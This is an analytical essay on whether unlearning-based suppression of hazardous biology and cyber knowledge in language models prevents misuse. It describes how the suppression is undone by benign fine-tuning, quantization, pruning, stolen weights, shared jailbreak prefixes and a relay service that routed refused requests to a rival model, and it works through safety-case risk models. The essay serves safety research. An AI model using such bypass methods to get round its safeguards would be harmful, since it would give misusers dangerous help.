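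### Why harmless data can restore hazardous knowledge

Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples can't teach a model virology, so it must be undoing whatever blocked the knowledge. Researchers disagree about which features of the training data matter.

*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, found that training on any of the harmless data it tried restored some of the forgotten material, and that data closer to it in subject restored more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, think this ranking came largely from the test procedure. The data sets differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more updates to the model. When they gave every set the same number of updates and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage disappeared. In a model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, training on meaningless "Lorem ipsum"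 filler restored about as much as training on text about Harry Potter.

Yoon and colleagues attribute more of the effect to sentence form. They trained a model to forget the full names of some invented authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets. One contained other facts about the same authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors. When the unlearning used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set never brought the forgotten names back, while the second did so within a few updates. Unlearning had mostly lowered the probability of the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had affected the names themselves less. Once the model relearned the phrase, it produced the names again. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning largely prevented this.

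Sentence form probably matters less for hazardous knowledge. Yoon and colleagues score similarity from 0 to 1 by counting the character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. The names experiment compared data sets that scored 0.45 and 0.23 for similarity to the forgotten questions. On WMDP, all three of BLUR's data sets scored between 0.18 and 0.22, so none was very similar in form to the hazardous questions. School mathematics problems aren't very similar in form to virology exam questions either.

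A more general explanation comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They split a model's activations on the forget set into directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and unlearning mainly changes the model along those. In their simplified model of training, the share of the change along direction *k* that *T* steps of relearning reverse is roughly

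1 − exp(−*c*·σₖ²·*T*),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% along another with a hundredth of the variance. Unlearning therefore makes most of its changes where further training can most easily reverse them.

The derivation assumes that the new training text has the same dominant directions as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues tested it by retraining the model on 80% of the hazardous material and asking about the remaining 20%, so they didn't show that mathematics problems meet this assumption. Mathematics problems plausibly meet it partly, because many kinds of text share the dominant directions.

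This makes screening customers' data a weak defence. A provider can filter out uploads about pathogens, but it could not sensibly reject school mathematics. A company could fine-tune a model into a homework helper and unknowingly give its users a model that answers questions about pathogens.

### Unlearning designed to survive further training

ILU is meant to solve this by adding a penalty to the unlearning loss. The penalty is λ·(dℓ/d*w*)² at *w* = 1, where ℓ is the model's loss on some harmless task, *w* is a number that multiplies the model's outputs, and λ sets the penalty's strength. When the derivative is near zero, later training on such tasks should change the model less and so disturb the suppression less. Wang and colleagues used only GSM8K for the penalty, but it also helped on the other five tasks. RMU with ILU rose from 32% to an average of only 35%.

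The August experiment is much less encouraging. It tested ILU versions released by Wang and colleagues' research group and found gains of 24 points with RMU and 17 with NPO, on the kind of data ILU normally trains against. The NPO version wrote incoherent text, so its gain may only be a change in which letters it preferred, but that doesn't explain the RMU gain. The two teams may have trained for different lengths of time or at different intensities, but a provider can't count on customers choosing the gentler settings.

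Xiao and colleagues' remedy directs unlearning towards the minor directions. Adding it to RMU made almost no difference by itself. After retraining on hazardous cybersecurity material, the model scored 53.9% with it and 54.6% without, compared with 57.6% for the original model. The remedy worked much better alongside CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from each training update. With both additions and a different unlearning loss, retraining raised the score only from 25.9% to 31.6%, and general ability hardly fell. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model retrained on two of five forgotten topics answered only 9 of 60 questions about the other three after 1,000 steps.

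If independent tests confirm such results, some forms of suppression are much harder to undo than RMU. A provider should assume that fine-tuning weakens suppression until its own tests show otherwise.

### Who can fine-tune a leading model, and on what terms

OpenAI is closing this route by phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It announced in a May 2026 update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that the service no longer accepts new users. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page confirms that their fine-tuned models will stay online until the base models are retired, so any knowledge restored in them could remain available well after the deadline.

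The models that customers can fine-tune are not OpenAI's newest. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists the GPT-4.1 family for training on pairs of good and bad answers. Reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a program that grades the model's answers, is available only for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, goes further by offering reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, released in August 2025, though only to customers it invites (*Reinforcement fine-tuning*). It also lets current customers continue training GPT-4o, according to a post on the company's blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

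A provider that offers no fine-tuning on its most capable models avoids the problem. One that does offer it needs at least three controls.

The first is to vet customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reported that OpenAI limited reinforcement fine-tuning to verified organisations when it introduced the service for o4-mini. Microsoft's invitations serve a similar purpose. Vetting makes malicious customers less likely and easier to trace, but it does not prevent accidental relearning.

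The provider also has to test every tuned copy for hazardous knowledge before the customer can use it. The test should include written answers, since multiple-choice scores can misrepresent what the model can explain. It also needs to measure general ability, to distinguish the return of hazardous knowledge from a broken model regaining its general abilities. Testing the finished model is more reliable than inspecting the training data, because malicious customers can design data that looks harmless and passes automated checks.

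Finally, the provider has to reapply the suppression after the customer's training and then test again. On an eight-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues needed only about 15 minutes for NPO and two hours for NPO with ILU, but five days for TAR, the method designed to resist tampering. The work grows with model size and the number of customers. Reapplying the suppression may also erase some of what the model learned from the customer's training, particularly if the customer works in biology.

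### The provider's own later training

Providers also keep training their models to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests, and they release updated versions. Wang and colleagues point out that unlearning is rarely the last training step in practice, though researchers usually test it as if it were. If training a customer's copy to sort news articles can undo RMU, the same training can undo it in the provider's copy.

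The provider's own further training is easier to control than customer fine-tuning, because the provider knows what it trained on and can unlearn last. Each new version then needs its own unlearning run and hazard test. Unlearning last can weaken the refusals that earlier training produced, so the provider may have to alternate between unlearning and refusal training until the model passes both the hazard test and a refusal test.

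It is unknown how much suppressed knowledge a commercial provider's later training restores. The experiments used small models and short, narrow tasks. Commercial training involves far more data and often includes reinforcement learning. It could restore more knowledge than the experiments did, or affect the suppression in some other way.

### How compression can undo suppression without an attacker

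Developers usually train a model with 16 bits for each weight. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. A 4-bit format allows only sixteen levels, which the software scales to fit each small group of weights. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) claim in *Forgetting That Sticks* that developers quantize every deployed model. That is hard to verify for closed models, but the paper reports large savings of three quarters of the memory and a half to two thirds of the running cost.

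Unlearning can disappear in the rounding. Sadhu and colleagues derive a limit on how far it can move a typical weight without harming other abilities. If unlearning changes *n* weights, the retain-set loss may rise by at most ε, and *F* is the average sensitivity of that loss to a weight, then the typical change is at most

√(2ε/(*n*·*F*)).

For a model with eight billion weights, they estimate that unlearning changes a weight by about 0.000002. The smallest gap between levels in a common 4-bit format is about 0.0008, some 380 times as large. A weight therefore rounds to a different level only if it was already very close to a boundary, and at most about one weight in 380 would be that close. This is consistent with *QUAIL* (2026), which found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning.

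Gap width can't be the whole explanation, because 8-bit formats also have gaps much wider than 0.000002. Yet *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found 8-bit quantization harmless for seven unlearning methods, while 4-bit quantization restored forgotten content. The few weights that cross a rounding boundary move by a whole gap, so part of the unlearning can survive in them. The outcome may depend on how much noise the rounding adds. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) fits this account because it traces the failure to directions in which a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the forgetting.

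The measured effect on hazardous knowledge is mostly small. Sadhu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 76% on WMDP biology beforehand. After 4-bit quantization, the gradient ascent model's score rose from 26% to 31%, the largest rise among the six. That model had lost most of its general ability, so the rise is hard to interpret. The NPO model's score fell from 44% to 42%, and the SimNPO model's stayed at 25%. The largest recovery was on cybersecurity with Qwen-3-8B, where the SimNPO model's score rose from 27% to 40%, compared with 54% before unlearning. The paper's abstract gives a maximum rise of 5 points and its introduction gives 6 to 7, but its table includes this rise of 13. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that forgotten knowledge generally returns after compression.

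Recovery is much larger in tests of memorised text and invented facts. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised SimNPO's score on one measure of forgotten text from 0 to 71, compared with 94 for the quantized original model. RMU's scores fell on all four measures. But a second small, unreviewed experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, found the opposite ranking. It also tested pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that the model gave to correct answers about invented authors.

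| Method | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2.8 | 3.3 | 67.2 | 18.7 | 97.9 | 93.8 |
| SimNPO | 8.8 | 9.6 | 21.0 | 11.2 | 33.3 | 93.5 |
| RMU | 6.7 | 8.3 | 64.9 | 12.4 | 96.3 | 94.0 |

The original model scored 99.2%, and a model never trained on the facts scored 10.4%. Pruning was so effective because unlearning made many of its changes in weights that were already small. In one type of layer, 76% of GradDiff's largest changes were in the smallest tenth of the weights. SimNPO made larger changes overall, which may be why it resisted 4-bit rounding better here.

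When the experimenter pruned 20% of the GradDiff model's weights, nearly all the forgotten facts returned, but the model's general usefulness score, an ordinary quality check, rose from 0.47 to 0.64. A provider looking only at that score would have missed the failure and thought pruning had improved the model.

The method's name and tests of the uncompressed model are therefore poor guides to whether suppression will survive compression. The provider has to run its hazard tests on the model it serves, with the same precision and pruning. If it also serves a cheaper version, it has to test both. When a version fails, the provider can serve it at 8 bits or use an unlearning method that accounts for rounding. *KUDA* (2026) offers one whose effect on WMDP survived 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. Khan and Sohel found a harsher trade-off, in which accuracy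 on the retain set collapsed once the forgetting was robust to 4-bit rounding.

### Stolen and published weights

Once outsiders have the weights, they no longer need to extract the knowledge through an API. The relevant measure is then *R*, the effort of restoring the knowledge with full access, which is tiny for most methods. Training on ten harmless examples was enough to restore it in Zephyr-7B after RMU. Wang and colleagues also trained that version on 60 examples of the hazardous text itself for one pass, and its score rose from 32% to 64%, the level of the original model. Anyone able to run a stolen frontier model could probably do that much training. Teaching the material to a model that never learned it, because its developer had filtered the pretraining data, should take more training.

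A thief may not have to do this if the provider also has an unsuppressed version, kept to serve approved users or as the starting point for future training. The provider then has two sets of weights to protect, and suppression makes no difference if the thief takes the unsuppressed set. The provider can delete the original, but then it can no longer serve that version to approved users or start again from it with a better unlearning method.

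Theft also lets one person undo the suppression for everyone else. Through an API, each misuser has to find a way around it or learn one from somebody else, and the provider can respond by changing the model. With leaked weights, one skilled person can restore the knowledge and upload the result. People who would never have searched for a jailbreak could then use the restored model on a service that hosts it, and the provider can't update or withdraw the copies.

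Unlike theft, deliberate release happens when the provider chooses, so the provider can test the model first. The relevant test is how much the model can do after a competent person has fine-tuned it. For RMU, that is nearly everything the original could do, so a low score before fine-tuning shouldn't reassure the provider. If the provider plans to publish the weights eventually, suppression protects the model only until then.

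## How much harm a higher cost prevents

If the first two premises hold, the provider has made the knowledge harder to get and kept it that way. The third premise is that this extra difficulty prevents some harm. It holds only if someone who would have succeeded in causing harm with an unsuppressed model gives up or fails with a suppressed one.

### Effort budgets

Suppose each would-be misuser will spend only a certain number of hours trying to get past a safeguard before giving up. Let *F*(*c*) be the share who give up within *c* hours. If suppression raises the time needed to extract the knowledge from *c*₀ to *c*₁ hours, it deters a share *F*(*c*₁) − *F*(*c*₀) of them.

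The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people's time budgets follow an exponential distribution, so the share who persist when getting the knowledge takes *c* hours is e^(−*c*/*m*), where *m* is the average budget in hours. The average is 2 hours in a casual group and 200 in a determined group. Suppression raises the time needed from 0.1 hours (six minutes) to 5 hours. Later, somebody publishes a bypass that takes half an hour to use.

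| Share who persist | Before suppression (0.1 hours) | After suppression (5 hours) | After the published bypass (0.5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual group | 95% | 8% | 78% |
| Determined group | about 100% | 98% | about 100% |

Suppression deters 87% of the casual group but only about 2% of the determined group. Once the bypass is public, suppression deters only 17% of the casual group.

The exponential shape is just a convenience. If nearly all casual misusers would give up after about two hours, making the knowledge take three hours to extract would deter almost all of them, but making it take one hour would deter almost none. The result for the determined group depends less on the shape, as long as few of its members would give up within a day.

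The premise is open to three objections in this example. The few who persist may cause most of the severe harm. People also share bypasses, and anyone who finds one model too difficult can try another, including an open-weight model they can run themselves.

### Casual and determined misusers

Suppose 990 of every 1,000 would-be misusers are casual and 10 are determined. With the numbers above, suppression cuts the number who persist from about 950 to about 90. If everyone who persists is equally dangerous, expected harm also falls by 90%. If a determined person is 1,000 times as dangerous as a casual one, it falls by only 10%. Expected harm halves if a determined person is about 80 times as dangerous.

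How much harm deterrence prevents depends on the type of harm. Many people can do moderate damage with scams or simple malware, so deterring most of them is valuable even if the most skilled criminals continue. Making a pathogen takes long, difficult work, so someone who gives up after an evening of failed prompts probably would not have finished it.

Developers' reports on the accounts they ban give some idea of who misuses models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better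 detection may explain part of the rise.

Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. According to ITPro, the least skilled people used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and medium skill using the model inside networks they had already broken into, not just to prepare.

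Individual cases support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims. Such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

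People who can't write malware themselves depend on the model and lose a lot if it stops helping, which partly supports the premise. But people with little skill may still put in a lot of effort. Someone who expects to earn money from ransomware may spend weeks looking for a bypass, or pay for one. The espionage operator had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and would be unlikely to give up after five hours of failed prompts.

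The biology cases look even less like casual misuse. Anthropic describes five, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on adapting avian influenza to mammals, even though classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. The classifiers seem to have made the help worse without making the researcher stop.

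These reports can't be used to estimate *F*. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, while Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. A person who tried twice, got nothing useful and left would seldom meet either standard. The reports therefore probably overstate how persistent misusers are, and the people a safeguard deters are the least likely to appear in them.

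### Turning bypass effort into risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed way to connect cost with harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

The developer first hires a red team, people who try to defeat the safeguards, and gives them a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each person gets the assistant to fulfil and how long this takes. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected assistant's. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause. The result is *E*(*r*), the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

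Experts then estimate *p*(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* hours of work, for someone without the assistant and for someone with the unprotected version. Each gives an annual risk

*R* = *a*·*D*·∫ *p*(*t*)·*f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time people put into an attempt. The calculation for the protected assistant uses the same formula with a slower curve. If an attempt normally uses *Q* requests an hour, then

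*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

A person facing safeguards reaches the same point as before, but *E*(*r*) hours later. The risk the assistant adds is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

In this calculation, the safeguard can prevent harm even if people get past it, because doing so takes time they could have spent on the rest of the attempt. How much time it takes depends on whether they have to do this work once or for every request.

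Another example with invented numbers shows the difference. The determined group has budgets averaging 200 hours. The chance of success after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is 3,000 hours without the model and 2,000 hours with the unprotected model. The unprotected model therefore speeds up the work by a factor of 1.5. Averaging over the budgets gives the following chances of success.

| Situation | Chance of success | Added by the model |
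|---|---|---|
| No model | 6.3% | – |
| Model without safeguards | 9.1% | 2.8 points |
| One bypass, taking 5 hours in total | 8.9% | 2.6 points |
| 15 minutes of bypassing per hour of other work | 7.4% | 1.2 points |
| 30 minutes of bypassing per hour of other work | 6.3% | 0 |

A single five-hour bypass hardly matters to the persistent few. But if they have to spend half an hour on bypassing for every hour of other work, the model saves them no time. Clymer and colleagues make a similar point about cases where jailbreaking an answer takes more time than the answer would save. The best reply to the objection about the persistent few is that suppression can make the model no more useful to them than a textbook, even if it doesn't make them give up.

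It is unclear whether suppression adds work for every answer or only once. Drawing repeated samples and checking them takes work for every answer. But irrelevant filler text undid ELM's suppression across a whole test, and some prefixes found with gradients did the same for other methods. Someone who had such a prompt would need almost no extra work for each further question.

A real novice who acted on a wrong answer would lose time, so Clymer and colleagues consider penalising red-team members for each incorrect answer they submit. Their main version has no penalty, which is simpler and errs towards overestimating the risk. The overestimate could be large for a suppressed model, because a novice could waste weeks in the laboratory on a fluent but wrong answer like those Łucki and colleagues got from the RMU model.

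The calculation also excludes the scientists in Anthropic's report and nearly all of the casual group in the first example. It covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and its distribution of effort comes from expert judgement.

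They leave unlearning out of their hypothetical developer's safeguards and describe current unlearning methods as fragile. But a provider could measure *E*(*r*) for a suppressed model by giving a red team that model and the same requests. The result would be much better evidence about the third premise than another multiple-choice score.

### Shared bypasses

One person's work to find a bypass can spare many others the same work. Clymer and colleagues use the term "universal jailbreak" for a simple procedure that turns any question into a prompt that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. The prefixes that worked across a whole biology test suggest that a bypass for suppression could come close to this.

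Some people sell ways around safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to language models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where the traffic came from and sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them, so its customers needed no skill at evading safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the relay network, but the operator was back within days. The platform bypassed regional blocks and refusals, but a similar service could just as easily sell prompts that undo suppression.

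A public bypass matters more the longer it keeps working. In the first example, 8% of the casual group persist when no bypass is available and 78% when one is. Suppose a new bypass appears every two months. On average, about 16% of the group persist if the provider fixes each bypass in a week, and about 43% if each fix takes a month.

The developer in the example safety case trains its assistant and classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. It also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if a novice might be able to afford them. With suppression, the developer would have to change the main model for each fix and then repeat the tests for hazardous knowledge and general ability, which would be demanding to do every day.

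Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because novices in the simulation needed a long time to complete an attempt. The developer in their example allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, so it could respond in time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or happen within days. It therefore applies better to biological weapons than to many cyberattacks.

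Someone who extracts an answer can also publish it. Later misusers then don't need the model for that piece of knowledge, so patching the model can't undo the leak. The safety-case calculation leaves this out because it treats attempts as independent. But readers of a published recipe would still have no adviser to explain it or correct their mistakes.

### Switching to open-weight models

A misuser can either get past the suppression or use something else, and the smaller of the two efforts is the one that matters. If the casual group could get equally good help from another model with one hour's effort, 61% would persist, however hard the suppression became to get past.

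Misusers do move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a growing number of the threat actors the company disrupted appeared to use several models, and its 2026 report of the same name adds that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. The platform that sent refused requests to a competitor did so automatically. If only one provider suppresses hazardous knowledge, its rivals' models can be the easiest substitutes. Even if every closed provider suppresses it, open-weight models remain available.

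Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, gives a more specific estimate for hacking. It estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on a whole network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers the second comparison weaker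 because it rests on fewer tests.

Safeguards on the open models were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. Price wasn't an obstacle either, since a long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Other evaluations confirm that a gap remains. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reported that a later open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the US leaders by a wide margin. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. These evaluations used different tests, so it is hard to tell whether the gap has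 widened since July.

Suppression therefore delays misuse of any particular hacking ability by perhaps half a year, until misusers can get the same help from a model without the suppression. Each more capable closed model starts a new delay for its new abilities, so the delay is always still in effect for some recent ability, but it doesn't get longer for older ones.

A delay prevents harm if defenders use it. Software companies can find and fix many vulnerabilities in a few months, particularly if they have early access to the closed model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for cyber defenders. Developing a vaccine or strengthening controls on laboratory supplies usually takes longer, so the same delay would prevent less harm in biology.

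The lag could also be quite different in biology. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, and Epoch's index measures general ability. An open model is a substitute only if it has the hazardous knowledge, which depends on what its developer trained it on. A provider deciding whether to suppress some area of biology would have to test the best open models on that area. If they already give the same help, suppression mostly inconveniences people who won't bother to switch, and the case for imposing it on legitimate users is weak.

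### What novices gained from models in the laboratory

Making a model's help harder to get prevents no harm if the help was useless. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, from June to August 2025. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

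The participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The participants received no protocols and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that also listed irrelevant chemicals.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The models may have helped with individual steps. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the group with models also reached each intermediate step the researchers tracked, with few exceptions.

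Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an unplanned analysis and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62. The models were worst at assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

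Taken at face value, these results mean that suppression in 2025 could at most have removed the small benefit the trial measured, because the trial compared a largely unprotected model with no model. Suppression might not have removed even that, because the clearest benefit was in growing human cells, a routine technique that a provider would presumably not suppress along with hazardous virology.

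The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and only 9 of 153 people finished the core tasks in that time, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials. Anyone able to make a dangerous virus from scratch would need to put in much more effort than that. A bypass that takes five hours once would add little to the total, so it matters a lot whether suppression adds effort to every question.

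But we can't tell from the trial how much help later models give. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the core tasks, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Better models, more practised users and tools built around the models could all increase the benefit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

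Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the 2025 trial, was well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that the company can no longer give this assurance for its current models. A provider therefore can't use the trial to argue that suppression has no harm to prevent. Anthropic's statement isn't evidence that the newer models do provide such help, however, and it concerns experts more than novices.

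### Inability arguments and safeguard arguments

A provider can defend releasing a model with an inability argument or a safeguard argument. In an inability argument, the provider claims that the model couldn't meaningfully help someone cause the harm even if every safeguard failed. In a safeguard argument, the provider concedes that the model could help but claims that safeguards make the help too hard to get. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper makes a safeguard argument because tests have already shown that its assistant is dangerous without safeguards.

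A model with suppressed knowledge scores near 25% on a hazardous biology test, just as a model that lacks the knowledge would. But the suppressed model can score far higher with a different prompt or a little more training. Its low score therefore measures only how well the safeguard works against a user who makes no attempt to defeat it. A provider may still be tempted to report that its model lacks the knowledge and needs no further protection.

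Suppression can support a safeguard argument, but only while the weights stay closed and attackers have no easy way around it, and the provider has to keep checking both conditions. It can't support an inability argument, which would require removing the knowledge. But if the model can't provide meaningful help even without suppression, an inability argument already succeeds, and the provider has little reason to suppress the knowledge.

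The provider therefore has to run its hazard tests on the unsuppressed model as well. These tests supply the safety-case calculation's curve for the unprotected assistant, which the provider needs to estimate how much harm suppression prevents and how bad a failure would be. Clymer and colleagues assume in their simulation that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like the unprotected version. The test results should also determine how carefully the provider guards the weights, since a thief could easily restore most of the knowledge.

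Testing only suppressed models would also hide progress, because each new model might know more about pathogens than the last and still score close to 25% after suppression. The provider's models could become dangerous without any change in its test results.

The simplest approach is to test a copy from just before the suppression, after training it to answer every request so that refusals don't hide what it knows. If the provider keeps training the model after suppressing it, that copy will lack whatever the model has learned since. The provider can then fine-tune a copy of the current model until the suppressed knowledge returns. Unlearning may have damaged this copy's reasoning, so a low score would not prove that the model would be harmless without the suppression, but a high score would be enough to rule out the argument that it is unable to cause harm.

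## What suppression costs legitimate users

The fourth premise is that legitimate users lose less than the prevented harm is worth. Most tests of unlearning would not detect this loss, because they use only hazardous questions and a broad general exam. A model can fail the hazardous questions, as intended, and do well on the exam, but still be of little use to a virologist.

### Why the damage spreads to nearby subjects

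Unlearning changes weights that also serve other subjects. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses this effect in simple models such as linear regression, where the prediction for an example with features *x* is the product *x*·θ, with θ the weights. If the model's error on a forgotten example *x*_f is *e*, one step of gradient ascent adds η·*e*·*x*_f to the weights, where η is the step size. The prediction for any other example *x*_q then changes by

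η·*e*·(*x*_f·*x*_q).

The last product is large when the two examples have similar features and zero when they share none, so each step does the most damage to examples that resemble the forgotten one.

In language models, harmless expertise closely resembles hazardous knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) points out that the two share technical vocabulary and that a model's early and middle layers process them in much the same way. The difference in purpose becomes clear mainly in the later layers.

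The choice of retain set can make this worse. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as a retain set, but they used general Wikipedia text instead because unlearning worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set. Similar text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to lose. But training on general Wikipedia text puts little pressure on the model to keep its knowledge of harmless virology.

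Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tested how far the damage spreads. They made 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages on ten subjects and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same subject and 2.4-fold on different subjects. NPO did much less damage, but in the same order. In a multiple-choice check of the gradient-ascent models, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the forgotten passages, and it fell almost as much on different subjects (2.9 points) as on other passages about the same subject (3.6 points).

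Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained 71% of the variation in damage on a held-out subject. A provider could use such predictions to compare forget sets before a full unlearning run.

### Testing the harmless expertise next to the hazard

In their August 2026 study, Diamant and colleagues recovered much of the suppressed knowledge with attacks when they had the weights. They also tested boundary knowledge. They had GPT-5.2 sort the WMDP questions into 25 categories per subject and write four harmless questions for each category, giving 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. For biology, they requested doctoral-level questions on topics such as how pathogens work, how they evolved and how to diagnose infections, without usable protocols. For cybersecurity, they requested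 questions about how vulnerabilities work and how to detect attacks, without working attack code.

Three language models, including GPT-5.2 itself, checked that the questions were correct, needed expertise and gave no practical help with an attack. A human expert also checked the cybersecurity questions, but none checked the biology questions because that would have taken too much of the specialists' time.

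The table gives scores in per cent. "Course biology" is the high-school and college biology part of the general exam.

| Model and method | Course biology | Boundary biology | Boundary cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 74.7 | 100 | 97 |
| RMU | 37.9 | 26 | 25 |
| ELM | 66.3 | 48 | 38 |
| NPO | 54.2 | 36 | 77 |
| SimNPO | 41.9 | 29 | 35 |
| OrthoGrad | 62.1 | 38 | 57 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 72.0 | 98 | 96 |
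| RMU | 69.2 | 47 | 46 |
| ELM | 46.3 | 28 | 35 |
| NPO | 37.4 | 26 | 56 |
| SimNPO | 60.1 | 67 | 62 |
| OrthoGrad | 57.7 | 36 | 30 |

Zephyr-7B after RMU is the clearest case of hidden damage. The model lost about one point on the whole general exam and three on course biology, but its boundary biology score fell from 98% to 47%. After ELM, Llama-3-8B lost six points on the general exam, while its boundary cybersecurity score fell from 97% to 38%.

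Suppression was barely selective. RMU removed 84% of Zephyr-7B's hazardous biology score and 70% of its boundary biology score, counting only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama-3-8B with NPO had the highest boundary score after unlearning, 77%, but its hazardous cybersecurity score fell only from 44% to 36%.

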